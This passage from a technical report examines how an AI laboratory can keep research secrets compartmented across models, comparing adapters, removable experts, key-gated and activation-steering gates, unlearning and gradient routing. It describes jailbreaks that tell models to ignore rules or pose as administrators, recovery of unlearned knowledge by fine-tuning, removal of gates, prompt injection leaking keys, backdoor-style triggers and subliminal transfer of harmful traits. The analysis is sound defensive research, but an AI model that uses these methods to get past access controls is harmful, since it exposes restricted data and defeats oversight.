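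An average gap is a weak test for research secrets, however, because the access advantage would hardly change if SUMMIT's agents had learned only one important ALPINE setting. Jayaraman and colleagues themselves say that probabilistic protection isn't good enough for access control. It's also unclear whether the agent got the 15 correct answers from general knowledge or from a leak. A laboratory could add invented facts to ALPINE's documents, such as a false name for an experiment, and check that only agents with ALPINE's adapter can state them.

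### People who belong to several compartments

Dr. Gupta belongs to both ALPINE and SUMMIT, and some of her tasks require both. Jayaraman and colleagues describe three ways to serve someone like her:

- **Activate** keeps one adapter for each compartment and switches on the relevant ones.
- **Merge** combines the existing ALPINE and SUMMIT adapters into one.
- **Union** trains a new adapter on the documents of both compartments together.

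*AC-LoRA* is closest to the first. It selects adapters by the user's permissions and by how similar the request is to each adapter's training documents. If it selects several, it combines their responses according to the similarity scores. It claims to strongly guarantee that information stays isolated.

Merging adapters takes little compute but can work badly. If engineers average two adapters, the result is ½(*B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂), which halves the effect of each. If they average the thin matrices first and then multiply, they get ¼(*B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂ + *B*₁*A*₂ + *B*₂*A*₁). The last two terms combine matrices from different adapters, which were not trained to work together.

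In the tests by Fleshman and colleagues, averaging the two best-matching adapters raised Mistral's perplexity from 1.9 to 34.8, and averaging three raised it to 43.0. Gemma's perplexity rose from 3.1 to 588 with two adapters and 1,456 with three. Each test page came from only one website, so a second adapter could add little useful information. Merging might work better for a question that needed both compartments, but these results are bad enough that a laboratory should test every merged adapter before using it.

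One explanation for the interference is that adapters change the weights in overlapping directions. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) tested a merging method that averages the direction of each adapter's change separately from its size. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the method's scores differed from those of ordinary averaging by less than 0.02 percentage points for pairs and triples of subjects such as art and history. The researchers suspect that the interference arises later in the model's calculations, where the adapters' effects interact in ways that averaging can't correct.

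Merged adapters on Llama 3.1 answered only about 0.5 per cent of the questions correctly. It's hard to tell how much merging reduced accuracy, because the paper's figures for single adapters vary widely. In a test of three subjects, the right adapter raised accuracy from 0.7 to 12.4 per cent. In a broader test on the same set of questions, the average gain was about 1.1 percentage points.

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues also calculated the Domain Distinguishability Index, which was about 0.65 for single adapters and about 0.61 for merged ones. A score of 0.65 means that, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack ranks the training text higher about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The researchers therefore say that separate adapters do not guarantee privacy.

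Jayaraman and colleagues treat a high score on the same index as desirable, because it shows that loading a compartment's adapter changes how the model behaves on that compartment's data. The two readings are compatible. A strong trace of ALPINE's documents in ALPINE's adapter is not a leak if only ALPINE's members can use the adapter, but it is a leak if the laboratory lets other people use it on the assumption that they can't learn about the documents it was trained on.

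The union design avoids merging, but the number of adapters can grow quickly. Ten compartments allow 2<sup>10</sup> − 1 = 1,023 non-empty sets of authorisations, each needing its own adapter. ALPINE belongs to 512 of these sets, so a single deletion from its documents would require engineers to retrain 512 adapters. Storage is less of a problem, because 1,023 adapters at 262 megabytes each would take up only 268 gigabytes.

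Many of these sets of compartments would have no users. FrontierOrg would need 40 adapters if its staff and agents used 40 of the sets. But the intersection rule gives an agent only the compartments its task requires, so the same person's agents may need a different set each day. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PERMIT* that adapters for fixed categories scale poorly as roles and permission levels multiply. This is a serious problem for the union design, but a smaller one if the laboratory keeps one adapter for each compartment.

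Gupta may not need a combined adapter. She could start one instance with ALPINE's adapter and another with SUMMIT's, then give both answers to a third instance that runs the base model without an adapter. The third instance's context would have the label {ALPINE, SUMMIT}. This approach needs no new training, but it takes more computation and may miss connections that depend on detailed knowledge of both compartments.

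### LOCKET and the trained router

In most of these designs, ordinary software checks the user's permissions. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes LOCKET, a system that involves the model itself in the check. Each organisation has a secret key, which it adds as a single token to a private copy of the model's vocabulary. The user's software puts the key at the start of the prompt. The base model processes the prompt, and a small trained network, the router, uses the model's internal state at the key's position to pick one adapter. The software then removes the key and runs the model with that adapter. If the key is wrong or missing, the router picks a "defended" adapter, which the researchers trained on data with the personal details removed or with other privacy protection.

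The router made no mistakes in tests. It is probably hard to trick, because these models process text from left to right. The internal state at the first position can't depend on anything later in the prompt, so a hidden instruction further down can't change the choice of adapter. A laboratory could also test the router on every entry in the vocabulary, which is unusually thorough for a trained component.

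Some leakage remained even with correct routing. In one test, the attacker had a passage from a human rights case with a name missing and a list of 50 candidates, so a random guess would be right 2 per cent of the time. On the Qwen3-8B model, the attack found the right name 52.6 per cent of the time with the correct key and 7.5 per cent without it. Some of the remaining success may come from clues in the passage, but the defended adapter had also been trained on the same cases. A separate test on a smaller model measured how well an attack could distinguish an adapter's training records from other records, with 0.50 representing chance. The attack scored 0.69 on the unscrubbed adapter, 0.63 on the scrubbed one and 0.50 on a version trained with added noise.

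For research secrets, the fallback should be the base model with no restricted adapter. Software can find and mask a name, but it would be much harder to mask every sentence from which a model could learn the ALPINE recipe.

LOCKET adds less than 4 per cent to response time, which is too little to be an objection. But a laboratory with a credential service doesn't need a trained router, because ordinary software can look up the permitted adapters in a table. Anyone who steals a LOCKET key can also use it until someone revokes it, and Shaaban and Elmahallawy leave misuse by authorised people out of scope.

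Their tests suggest that an adapter's size also affects how much it leaks. With the correct key, the attack recovered 19.6 per cent of names from a rank 4 adapter and 34.6 per cent from a rank 16 one. An adapter large enough to be useful to ALPINE's staff will probably also let a thief extract more.

### Separate models and removable experts

The strictest design trains a separate model for each compartment on data that excludes every other compartment's secrets. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls separate models a "gold standard", because a model can't reveal restricted data that it was never trained on. This design is also extremely expensive, since the laboratory has to train and run a whole model for each set of permissions. Adapters cost less, but Roland and colleagues warn that they may be too small to learn everything that a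 fully trained model could learn from a large dataset.

Training a separate model for each access level can also make the models much less useful, because each level has limited data (*DOMBA*, 2024). *DOMBA* instead trains two models on different access levels and combines their predictions with an average that stays close to the smaller number, such as the harmonic mean. If a model that has seen ALPINE's documents gives a secret word a probability of 0.9 and a model that hasn't gives it 0.01, the harmonic mean is about 0.02. The combined system rarely produces the secret word, but it can still use what both models learned. This protects a secret only if it isn't in both sets of training data.

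FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, is between an adapter and a separate model. It is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of the model's large blocks of weights, called experts. Each data owner takes a copy of a shared public model and trains a new expert on its own data, while the public expert and the other shared weights stay fixed. The owners can then combine their experts without pooling their documents. Leaving out ALPINE's expert removes every weight trained on ALPINE's data.

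Roland and colleagues built removable modules differently, with a method called GRAM. They train one model on all the data and give each restricted subject its own small module. Training on a restricted text always updates the module for its subject, and sometimes also updates the shared weights (half the time in their main experiment). Updating the shared weights helps the model learn, but may leave some restricted knowledge there after engineers remove the module.

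The researchers tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. With the module for a subject removed, the model did about as badly on that subject as one that had never seen the data. This was still roughly true after the researchers tried to restore the knowledge with a small amount of further training. Training one GRAM model took a fifth as much compute as training five separate models.

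The table shows what must work in each design for an agent in SUMMIT to run without ALPINE's secrets. All the designs assume that the base model has never learned those secrets.

| Design | Does the SUMMIT agent run without any weights trained on ALPINE? | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model | Yes | Data labels |
| FlexOlmo, without ALPINE's expert | Yes | The software that loads experts |
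| AdapterSwap, AC-LoRA and *Permissioned LLMs* | Yes | The software that checks permissions |
| LOCKET | Only if the fallback adapter learned nothing from ALPINE | The trained router |
| GRAM, without ALPINE's module | No, because the shared weights also learned from it | The training method |

For the designs in the second and third rows, the laboratory can keep ALPINE's file off the server that runs SUMMIT's agents, so a software error can't load it.

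*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that clean separation is impractical because restricted knowledge is deeply entangled with a model's general abilities. The paper uses this argument to support a rival method, but the argument has some merit. Roland and colleagues trained models on children's stories with some story types left out. On one of the omitted types, the filtered model still performed as well as a model trained on all the data does 65 per cent of the way through its training, because the other stories contained most of what it needed. Similarly, a model trained without ALPINE's documents may still be good at designing training recipes, but it will lack ALPINE's particular results.

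### Running the variants and replacing the base model

Ten complete models of 67 gigabytes each need 670 gigabytes of memory, while one base model with ten adapters needs about 70 gigabytes. A server can keep the base model and all ten adapters loaded and apply a different adapter to each request.

The saving depends on compartments sharing a server, though, and that server then holds all their secrets in memory. The server also stores parts of its calculations to reuse when two prompts begin the same way. If it reused calculations made with ALPINE's adapter for a request from SUMMIT, the answer could carry traces of ALPINE's secrets, so the stored calculations need labels too. A laboratory that follows RAND's higher levels would probably give its most sensitive compartments their own servers, even though each server would need its own copy of the base model. It could still let less sensitive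 compartments share a server.

Adapters also go out of date when the base model is replaced. *B* and *A* are corrections to one particular *W*, so they generally don't work on a new base model, even if its matrices are the same size. If FrontierOrg replaces its base model four times a year, it has to train and test 40 adapters a year for its ten compartments. If it had an adapter for each of the 1,023 sets of compartments, it would have to train 4,092. Each compartment also has to keep its training data in usable form and have someone cleared to check the results. During a changeover, the laboratory may have to run both the old and new base models so that no compartment loses its tools.

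### Training the next base model on pooled work

Training the next base model on the work of agents from all ten compartments is the easiest way to lose this separation. ALPINE's secrets would then be in the shared weights as well as in a removable file, so withholding ALPINE's adapter would do very little to protect them. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that training on internal data can leak it to unauthorised users in this way.

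To prevent this, a laboratory can label its models as well as its documents. A model's label, *M*, should include every compartment whose data it learned from, and a variant should inherit its base model's label. An agent's context label, *C*, should start as *M* instead of the empty set, so an agent that uses SUMMIT's adapter would start with {SUMMIT}. If the base model had learned from all ten compartments, every agent would start with all ten names and could write only to places where every reader belonged to all ten. The labels would accurately record which data the laboratory had used to train the model, but the restriction would bring work to a halt.

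A shared base model should therefore learn only from documents that all its users may read, which depends on accurate labels. If engineers select 50 million documents and one in 10,000 is wrongly labelled as unrestricted, 5,000 restricted documents enter the training data. Roland and colleagues report that when only some of the data had labels, GRAM removed restricted abilities far better than filtering did. GRAM could be a useful second defence, but the laboratory would still need to find the mislabelled documents.

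### Training one variant on another's outputs

Separation can also fail when nobody trains on a restricted document. Suppose SUMMIT's engineers need practice problems for their model and use ALPINE's variant to write them, because it is the best at mathematics. Training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" is common and often works well. But the problems may contain hints about the ALPINE recipe, such as an unusual choice of numbers in an example. A reviewer could look for obvious hints.

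Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that traits can pass from one model to another in a way that a reviewer would probably miss. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained a student model only on them, and the student also came to prefer owls. Other traits, including a tendency to give harmful answers, passed through computer code and written reasoning.

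The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the base model have weights *θ* and the teacher have weights *θ* + *δ*, where *δ* is a small change. For any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by roughly *Jδ*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student starts at *θ* and learns to copy the teacher's output, its first step is proportional to *J*<sup>T</sup>*Jδ*. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

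*δ*<sup>T</sup>*J*<sup>T</sup>*Jδ* = |*Jδ*|²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the prompt is about. A student with a different base model has different weights and a different *J*, so nothing ensures that copying the output will reproduce the same change.

Variants made from one base model automatically meet this condition. Sharing a base reduces the storage and compute that adapters need, but it also makes this kind of transfer possible.

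Later work suggests that the effect is real but easy to disrupt. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced much of it to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the effect, and even rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

Both studies dealt with broad traits such as preferences, which are much simpler than a research secret. A student might pick up ALPINE's preference for one family of techniques this way. Learning the 20 choices in its recipe from lists of unrelated numbers would be much harder, and neither study demonstrated anything like it. A laboratory should worry more about outputs that openly contain a secret.

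The same labelling rule covers both risks. Everything ALPINE's variant writes should have the label {ALPINE}, even a list of numbers, and any model trained on it should inherit that label. SUMMIT's engineers could then use the practice problems only if ALPINE's owner approved a mediated transfer. Having the plain base model write the problems would usually be easier for them.

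## Whether knowledge in one set of weights can be compartmented

Separate adapters and models take work to train, test and replace. It would be simpler to train one model on every compartment's documents and have it answer each person according to their permissions. Some laboratories may also have already trained a general model on their secrets and want to restrict who can get them from it. Researchers have tried several ways to restrict access within one model, and some would protect ALPINE's recipe from an agent in SUMMIT much better than others.

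### The never-trained test

A shared model respects the boundary around ALPINE if, to everyone outside ALPINE, it behaves as though nobody had trained it on ALPINE's data.

To make this exact, let *D* be all the training data. Let *D*<sub>*c*</sub> be the data of compartment *c*, including anything derived from it that the compartment's owner hasn't released. Let *A* be the training procedure, which turns data into a model. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models, and the test has to compare probabilities. For every user *u* outside *c* and every set *O* of possible conversations,

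P(*u*'s conversation with *A*(*D*) is in *O*) = P(*u*'s conversation with *A*(*D* ∖ *D*<sub>*c*</sub>) is in *O*).

The model on the right was trained on everything except the compartment's data. The test compares whole conversations because a user can ask many questions and base each one on earlier answers.

A model can pass this test and still guess a secret, if a model without the compartment's data would guess it equally often. It can also fail by refusing to answer. Suppose Evans, who belongs only to SUMMIT, asks a model to explain 40 published techniques, of which ALPINE uses 20. If the model refuses to discuss those 20 and explains the rest, he learns which techniques ALPINE uses. The model fails the test because one without ALPINE's data would have explained all 40.

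The result also depends on what the user can do with the model. Someone who can only ask questions sees only its answers, while someone with a copy of the weights can also study the model's internal calculations or train it further. Many people and agents in an AI laboratory have access to the weights because their job is to train models. For example, an agent in SUMMIT that tests new datasets might fine-tune the company's general model ten times a day.

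A laboratory can approximate this test with invented facts, as it might when checking an adapter, because training a large model twice just to run it would be too expensive. Before training, engineers invent 1,000 settings, choose 500 at random and add them to ALPINE's documents. After training, they use SUMMIT's permissions to ask the model about all 1,000. If the boundary holds, the model should do equally well on both halves. If it guesses about 10 per cent of them correctly, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about four percentage points, so a small leak might go unnoticed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues already recommend planting slightly altered recipes at level 4 to trace leaks. If a model in SUMMIT can recite one of those, ALPINE's documents were in its training data.

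### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one part of a dataset can affect the result of a calculation. Here the result is the trained model, and the protected part is a whole compartment. For every set *O* of possible models, training must satisfy

P(*A*(*D*) ∈ *O*) ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> · P(*A*(*D* ∖ *D*<sub>*c*</sub>) ∈ *O*) + *δ*,

and the same must hold with the two datasets swapped. If *ε* and *δ* are both zero, the compartment's data has no effect on the model, which therefore passes the never-trained test even against someone who has the weights. Larger values allow larger differences. Suppose a model without ALPINE's data would name a certain ALPINE setting 1 per cent of the time. If *δ* is negligible and *ε* is 1, training on ALPINE's data can raise this to at most 2.7 per cent. If *ε* is 5, the limit is 148 per cent, which is no limit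 at all.

Most uses of differential privacy protect one person or one record. Protecting a compartment is much harder, because the guarantee weakens as the protected group grows. If training protects each document with *ε* = 1, the guarantee for a compartment of 10,000 documents weakens to *ε* = 10,000. To get *ε* = 1 for the compartment this way, engineers would need *ε* = 0.0001 for each document.

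Developers could instead protect each compartment directly. At every training step, they would calculate how each compartment's data would change the weights, shrink any change above a fixed size, average the changes, and add enough random noise to hide any one compartment's contribution. The noise in the average is small with 10,000 contributors, but it is 1,000 times larger with ten compartments and could easily prevent the model from learning what it was supposed to learn.

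A more basic problem is that ALPINE's own staff use the same weights. If those weights barely depend on ALPINE's data, they are barely more useful to ALPINE than a model trained without it. Differential privacy could help a shared model learn things that many compartments have in common, such as how to use the company's software. Even with better engineering, it can't give ALPINE's staff a model that has learned ALPINE's recipe while hiding the recipe from someone who has the same weights.

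### Four claims of different strength

A laboratory that says its shared model "doesn't reveal ALPINE's secrets" could mean any of four things. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Claim | Does the model pass for someone who can only ask questions? | Does it pass for someone who can retrain the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody trained the model on the secret | Yes | Yes |
| Engineers removed the part that held the secret | Yes, if the other weights learned nothing from it | Yes, on the same condition |
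| Unlearning suppressed the secret | Possibly | Usually not |
| A gate withholds the secret | Only if it imitates a model without the secret | No |

The ranking assumes that engineers implement each method well. If careless filtering leaves hundreds of ALPINE's documents in a model's training data, that model could reveal more than one with a well-made removable part. Adapters and separate experts support the claim about removable parts, provided that the base model was never trained on the compartment's documents.

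### Gating with a secret key

Gating leaves knowledge in a model but trains or steers the model to withhold it from unauthorised users. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *SUDOLM* with a key of ten random tokens. An authorised user's software puts the key at the start of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question. The model answers restricted questions when the key is present and should refuse them otherwise.

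The training uses pairs of answers to each question, one preferred and one rejected. For a restricted question with the key, the preferred answer is a detailed one and the rejected answer is a refusal. Without the key, the researchers swap them. Let *r*₊ be the amount by which training has raised the logarithm of the preferred answer's probability, and let *r*₋ be the same for the rejected answer. Training reduces

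−log *σ*(*β*(*r*₊ − *r*₋)),

where *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and *β* is a fixed constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so the model learns to change its behaviour when the key is present. Attackers use the same mechanism to plant hidden triggers in models, and Liu and colleagues describe their key as a backdoor trigger.

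The researchers tested the method on two kinds of restricted knowledge. They used about 7,300 medical questions that patients had asked doctors online, and facts about 20 of the 200 fictional authors they had first taught the models about. With the key, the models did almost as well on restricted questions as models without a gate, and their general abilities hardly changed.

The paper reports the gate's accuracy, precision and recall. Readers can use these figures to estimate how often the models answered restricted questions without the key, assuming the tests contained the mix of questions suggested by the scores of two simple baselines.

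| Model | Medical questions answered without the key | Questions about restricted authors answered without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.8% | 17% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 11% |

The gate worked well for a whole subject but much less well for particular people within a subject. This suggests that it may protect research secrets poorly, because ALPINE's documents cover the same subject as thousands of public papers. The paper also reports that the models refused every restricted question that came with a wrong key, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for the fictional authors.

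The researchers tested security only by guessing keys, trying ten random keys at each of three lengths, and none worked. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10<sup>45</sup> possible ten-token keys, so an attacker would sooner rephrase the question or steal the key than guess it. The key is in the context of every authorised agent, so it may also be in their logs, and a malicious instruction in a web page could trick an agent into repeating it. Everyone shares the same fixed key, so a laboratory would have to retrain the model to withdraw one person's access.

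Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design has only two levels, authorised and unauthorised. A laboratory with ten compartments would need at least ten keys and would have to train the model to respond correctly to people who hold several keys.

### Gating by steering activations

Two methods from 2026 change the model's calculations as it runs and leave its weights unchanged. For every token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. The same question produces different activations depending on whether the system prompt says the user works in finance or in legal affairs.

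*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* uses these differences in three steps:

1. For each group of users, software records the activations that sample questions produce in a few middle layers, and averages them. The average is the group's anchor.
2. When someone asks a question, the software measures how far the activation is from the anchor for that person's group.
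3. If the distance is small, the model answers normally. If it is very large, the model refuses. In between, the software moves the activation towards the user's own anchor and slightly away from the anchors of groups the user doesn't belong to.

If *h* is the activation, *a* is the anchor for the user's own group and *b*<sub>*j*</sub> are the anchors for the other groups, the new activation is

*h* + 0.6(*a* − *h*) − 0.02 Σ<sub>*j*</sub>(*b*<sub>*j*</sub> − *h*).

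The steering method needs no training. The researchers tested it on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using 11,000 invented questions for five company departments. Attackers who pretended to have another role succeeded about 90 per cent of the time when the models had a general instruction, about 30 per cent when the system prompt contained written access rules, and 8 to 10 per cent with steering. Steering made the models 10 to 25 per cent slower.

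PERMIT, the system that Sun and colleagues built, trains a small correction for each permission level. They compared activations with and without a permission instruction and found that the differences lay mostly in a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations contain 3,584 numbers, 13 directions accounted for 80 per cent of the variation. PERMIT projects the activation onto a small set of directions like these, *z* = *Rh*, adjusts the result to *z*′ = *Wz* + *b*, and adds the difference back to the activation:

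*h*′ = *h* + *α**R*<sup>T</sup>(*z*′ − *z*).

All users share *R*, while each permission level has its own *W* and *b*. These corrections add less than 0.002 per cent to the number of weights. The table shows how often the models disclosed restricted information in a test with medical, financial and staff records.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No access control | 96.8% | 97.0% |
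| Written rules in the system prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| ControlNet, an earlier steering method | 1.0% | 17.7% |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 2.5% |

When attackers told the Llama model to ignore its rules or act as an administrator, PERMIT's leakage rose to 1.0 per cent, compared with 14.0 per cent for written rules. PERMIT also preserved much more of the permitted information than ControlNet.

These are good results for such a small correction, but neither study tested whether a model can withhold secrets it learned in training, which is what a laboratory most needs to know. In the PERMIT test, the restricted records were in the model's context, and a laboratory can protect such records more reliably by not retrieving them. The anchoring study used invented company data and left the models' weights unchanged, so it measured only whether answers stayed within a department's permitted scope. Its main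 measure of violations counted restricted terms, so it could have missed an idea disclosed in other words.

If each question has a 2.5 per cent chance of causing a disclosure, the chance of at least one disclosure in 100 independent questions is about 92 per cent. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend using PERMIT in addition to existing access controls.

All three gates leave the secret in the weights, where anyone who gets past the gate can use it. Running the model without the steering software removes that gate completely, and the anchoring study excludes such tampering from the attacks it considers. Someone who can fine-tune the SudoLM model can train it to stop refusing. An agent in SUMMIT might even weaken that gate by accident while fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers.

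### Unlearning and recovery

Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model forget particular data without retraining it from scratch. Ordinary training changes the weights to make a text more likely. Gradient ascent, a common unlearning method, changes them to make the text to be forgotten less likely, usually while continuing normal training on other text to preserve the model's general abilities. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know" or restrict the changes to an adapter.

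If a model stops answering questions about ALPINE, the information may be gone or only harder to reach. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger devised a test to distinguish these cases. An attacker fine-tuned the model on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove. Deeb and Roger then asked the model about other facts from the same collection, chosen so that nobody could guess them from the attacker's facts. Any improvement on these must have come from information still in the weights.

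For knowledge that models had learned in their original training, the attack recovered 88 per cent of their accuracy before unlearning. Suppose a general model can state 90 per cent of ALPINE's 100 settings, and engineers then apply one of these methods. A former employee who remembers 50 of the settings fine-tunes the model on them. At the same rate of recovery, the model would correctly state about 79 per cent of the 50 he doesn't remember. This takes very little computing power, but he needs a copy of the weights or permission to fine-tune them.

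Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning may look stronger than it is when researchers test it on facts they added by fine-tuning. Many studies add facts this way to control what the model knows. The SudoLM test did so with facts about fictional authors, although it gated the facts instead of trying to remove them. A laboratory whose secrets entered the model during its main training shouldn't rely on results from facts added by fine-tuning.

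Recent work still leaves it unclear whether knowledge in one set of weights can be compartmented. *K-Bench* (2026) evaluates thirteen unlearning methods for AI agents. It notes that methods that change the weights rely on a model's answers to a set of test questions as sufficient evidence of what it still knows. Methods that act only while the model runs, such as editing activations or filtering its reasoning, preserve its general abilities better but may leave the underlying knowledge intact.

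Unlearning is still useful after an accident. If engineers discover that 200 of ALPINE's documents got into the general model's training data, they can apply unlearning the same afternoon. This should at least stop the model from revealing the contents in response to casual questions. Meanwhile, they should keep the weights away from anyone outside ALPINE and retrain from a version saved before the mistake.

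### Deciding where a model stores what it learns

Unlearning is difficult partly because ordinary training can store a fact anywhere in the model. Localisation controls where the fact is stored during training, so engineers know which weights to remove later.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by changing one step of training. For each text, a model makes predictions, and software calculates the error. It then calculates a gradient for every weight, a number that shows how a small change in that weight would affect the error. Ordinary training uses all the gradients to adjust the weights. Gradient routing first multiplies each gradient by a number that depends on the text, usually 1 or 0:

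*w* ← *w* − *η* · *m*(*x*) · *g*.

Here *w* is a weight, *g* is its gradient, *η* is the size of the training step and *m*(*x*) is the multiplier for text *x*. When the text comes from ALPINE, *m*(*x*) is 1 for weights in the region reserved for ALPINE and 0 for all others. The text still passes through the whole model, so predictions about ALPINE can draw on general knowledge, but training on it changes only the weights in ALPINE's region.

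Suppose a model predicts the best value of a training setting as *s* + *a*, where *s* is a shared weight and *a* belongs to ALPINE. Public papers recommend 3, so *s* = 3 and *a* = 0, but ALPINE has discovered that 5 works better. An ordinary training step on ALPINE's document might raise both weights by 1. If engineers then deleted *a*, the model would predict 4, halfway to the secret value. With routing, training raises only *a*, to 2. The complete model then predicts 5, and without *a* it predicts 3 again.

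The same example suggests that forgetting to label one of ALPINE's documents does less harm with routing than with filtering. Filtering is meant to keep those documents out of the training data. If one is missed, the model predicts 3, the document's value is 5, and training moves *s* towards the secret. With routing, the complete model already predicts 5 because it was trained on the labelled documents, so the error is zero and the unlabelled document doesn't change *s*. Real models are much less tidy, but *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) measured a similar effect, in which unlabelled texts on the subject to be removed mostly changed the weights reserved for that subject.

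That paper introduces selective gradient masking, an improved version of the method. The earlier version blocks gradients as they pass between some of the layers, while the new one blocks the gradients of the weights themselves and can do so in every layer. It does less damage to the rest of the model and keeps more of the restricted knowledge out of the shared weights.

The researchers trained models on Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology. They compared their method, selective gradient masking, with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles classified as biology, which left biological facts in articles about medicine. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and the environment, so the model lost a lot of knowledge it was supposed to keep. Selective gradient masking removed more biology than either filter for the same loss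 of other knowledge.

A laboratory that filtered out ALPINE's secrets would face a similar choice. If it removed only ALPINE's own files, SUMMIT's reports might still mention what ALPINE had discovered. If it removed everything related to training recipes, the model would lose much of what makes it useful for research.

Filtering still supports the stronger claim when the labels are accurate, because the model has no restricted knowledge. It also requires no change to the training method. Localisation is more attractive when many labels are missing or wrong, or when one model has to serve people both inside and outside the compartment.

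GRAM, Roland and colleagues' system of removable modules, is a later form of the same idea. It resists a small amount of further training, which is better evidence about recovery, but someone with more data and computing power might still recover the removed knowledge. GRAM also can't guarantee that the shared weights hold nothing from ALPINE, because those weights are trained on some of the restricted texts.

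### Is knowledge too entangled to separate?

The anchoring study claims that restricted knowledge is too entangled with a model's general abilities to separate. That may well be true of an ordinary finished model, and the recovery of supposedly unlearned facts fits that view. Localisation avoids the problem by controlling where a model stores knowledge as it learns, so it mostly concerns different models and need not contradict the study.

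The anchoring study doesn't test its claim about entanglement, either. It compares steering only with instructions in the prompt, not with any method that divides the weights. The separate clusters in the activations show that a model processes a question differently when the permissions change, which is why steering works, but they don't show where knowledge is stored.

Part of the objection still holds, because some knowledge belongs to two subjects. Facts about how drugs affect cells are both biology and medicine, and no training method can put them entirely in one region of the weights without making the model worse at the other subject. How much this matters for research depends on the kind of secret.

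**A single setting** might be the share of code in the training data or the number of steps in a warm-up phase. Such a secret isn't very entangled with other knowledge, because a model can be excellent at research without knowing one number, so localisation should suit it well. But a single missed copy may be enough for the shared weights to learn it, and the usual measurements wouldn't reveal the failure. Suppose engineers test the model on a million tokens of ALPINE's text, and the secret number is one of them. If the probability that the model gives to the right number falls from 90 per cent to 1 in 3,000, the average error rises by only about 0.000008. To detect the failure, the engineers would have to ask the model about the number directly. Gating is a particularly poor choice for this kind of secret, because one leaked answer reveals all of it.

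Suppose ALPINE has found a better way to order the training data by combining three published ideas. The published ideas belong in the shared weights, while ALPINE's region should hold the combination and the evidence that it works. The biology experiment is the closest match, since it also involved knowledge that overlaps with neighbouring subjects. It suggests that a laboratory could remove much of what the model learned about the technique without ruining its general knowledge of training methods. The model might still come up with the combination by itself, but so might a model without ALPINE's data, and the never-trained test allows for that.

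A model that learns from the results of 5,000 of ALPINE's training runs could become good at judging which ideas that look promising in small tests will fail in large ones. This skill isn't written down in any document, so engineers can't search for it or ask the model to repeat it. They can label all 5,000 results and send everything learned from them to ALPINE's region. The entanglement argument is strongest here, because good judgement about experiments is close to general research ability. Storing that judgement only in ALPINE's region gives every other team a less capable research agent, but if it is stored in the shared weights, nobody knows which weights to remove.

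A laboratory could test for this kind of leak by describing pairs of ALPINE's experiments and asking the model which one in each pair did better. If a comparable small model without ALPINE's data is right 60 per cent of the time, a shared model with ALPINE's region removed should also score about 60 per cent. Engineers would need several thousand pairs to reliably detect a difference of three percentage points. The localisation experiments covered subjects such as biology, virology and a programming language, so they provide very little evidence about judgement.

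One secret can take all three forms. If engineers remove a recipe's settings but leave the judgement that produced them, an agent may need far fewer experiments to rediscover them.

### RAND's training rule, applied inside the laboratory

From level 2 upward, the RAND framework restricts training on research secrets. A laboratory shouldn't train indiscriminately on its most sensitive secrets if people outside can see the resulting model's answers. It must review any use of documents, design notes or evaluation data that contain secrets, keep the resulting model within the same security boundary, and make sure that the model's answers don't meaningfully increase the risk of a leak beyond that boundary.

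Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote this rule mainly with outsiders in mind. A company could follow it by training a general model on every team's documents and letting only its own staff use the model. Need-to-know requires a boundary around each compartment, not just around the company. The table assumes that the laboratory has reviewed each use.

| Model | Users | Allowed if the boundary is the company? | Allowed if the boundary is the compartment? |
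|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on ALPINE's documents | ALPINE | Yes | Yes |
| General model trained on every compartment's documents | All staff | Yes | No |
| The same general model with a gate | All staff | Yes | No |
| Model with a region for ALPINE, which engineers remove before use | SUMMIT | Yes | Only if tests find no important secrets in the shared weights |
| Model trained on SUMMIT's files and the summary for Dr. Chen | SUMMIT | Yes | No, because Evans and Farah may not read the summary |

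The phrase "meaningfully increase the risk" is open to interpretation. The never-trained test makes it clearer by letting reviewers compare the proposed model with one that had no access to the compartment's data. If the proposed model helps people in SUMMIT learn ALPINE's secrets and the other doesn't, reviewers should reject the proposal.

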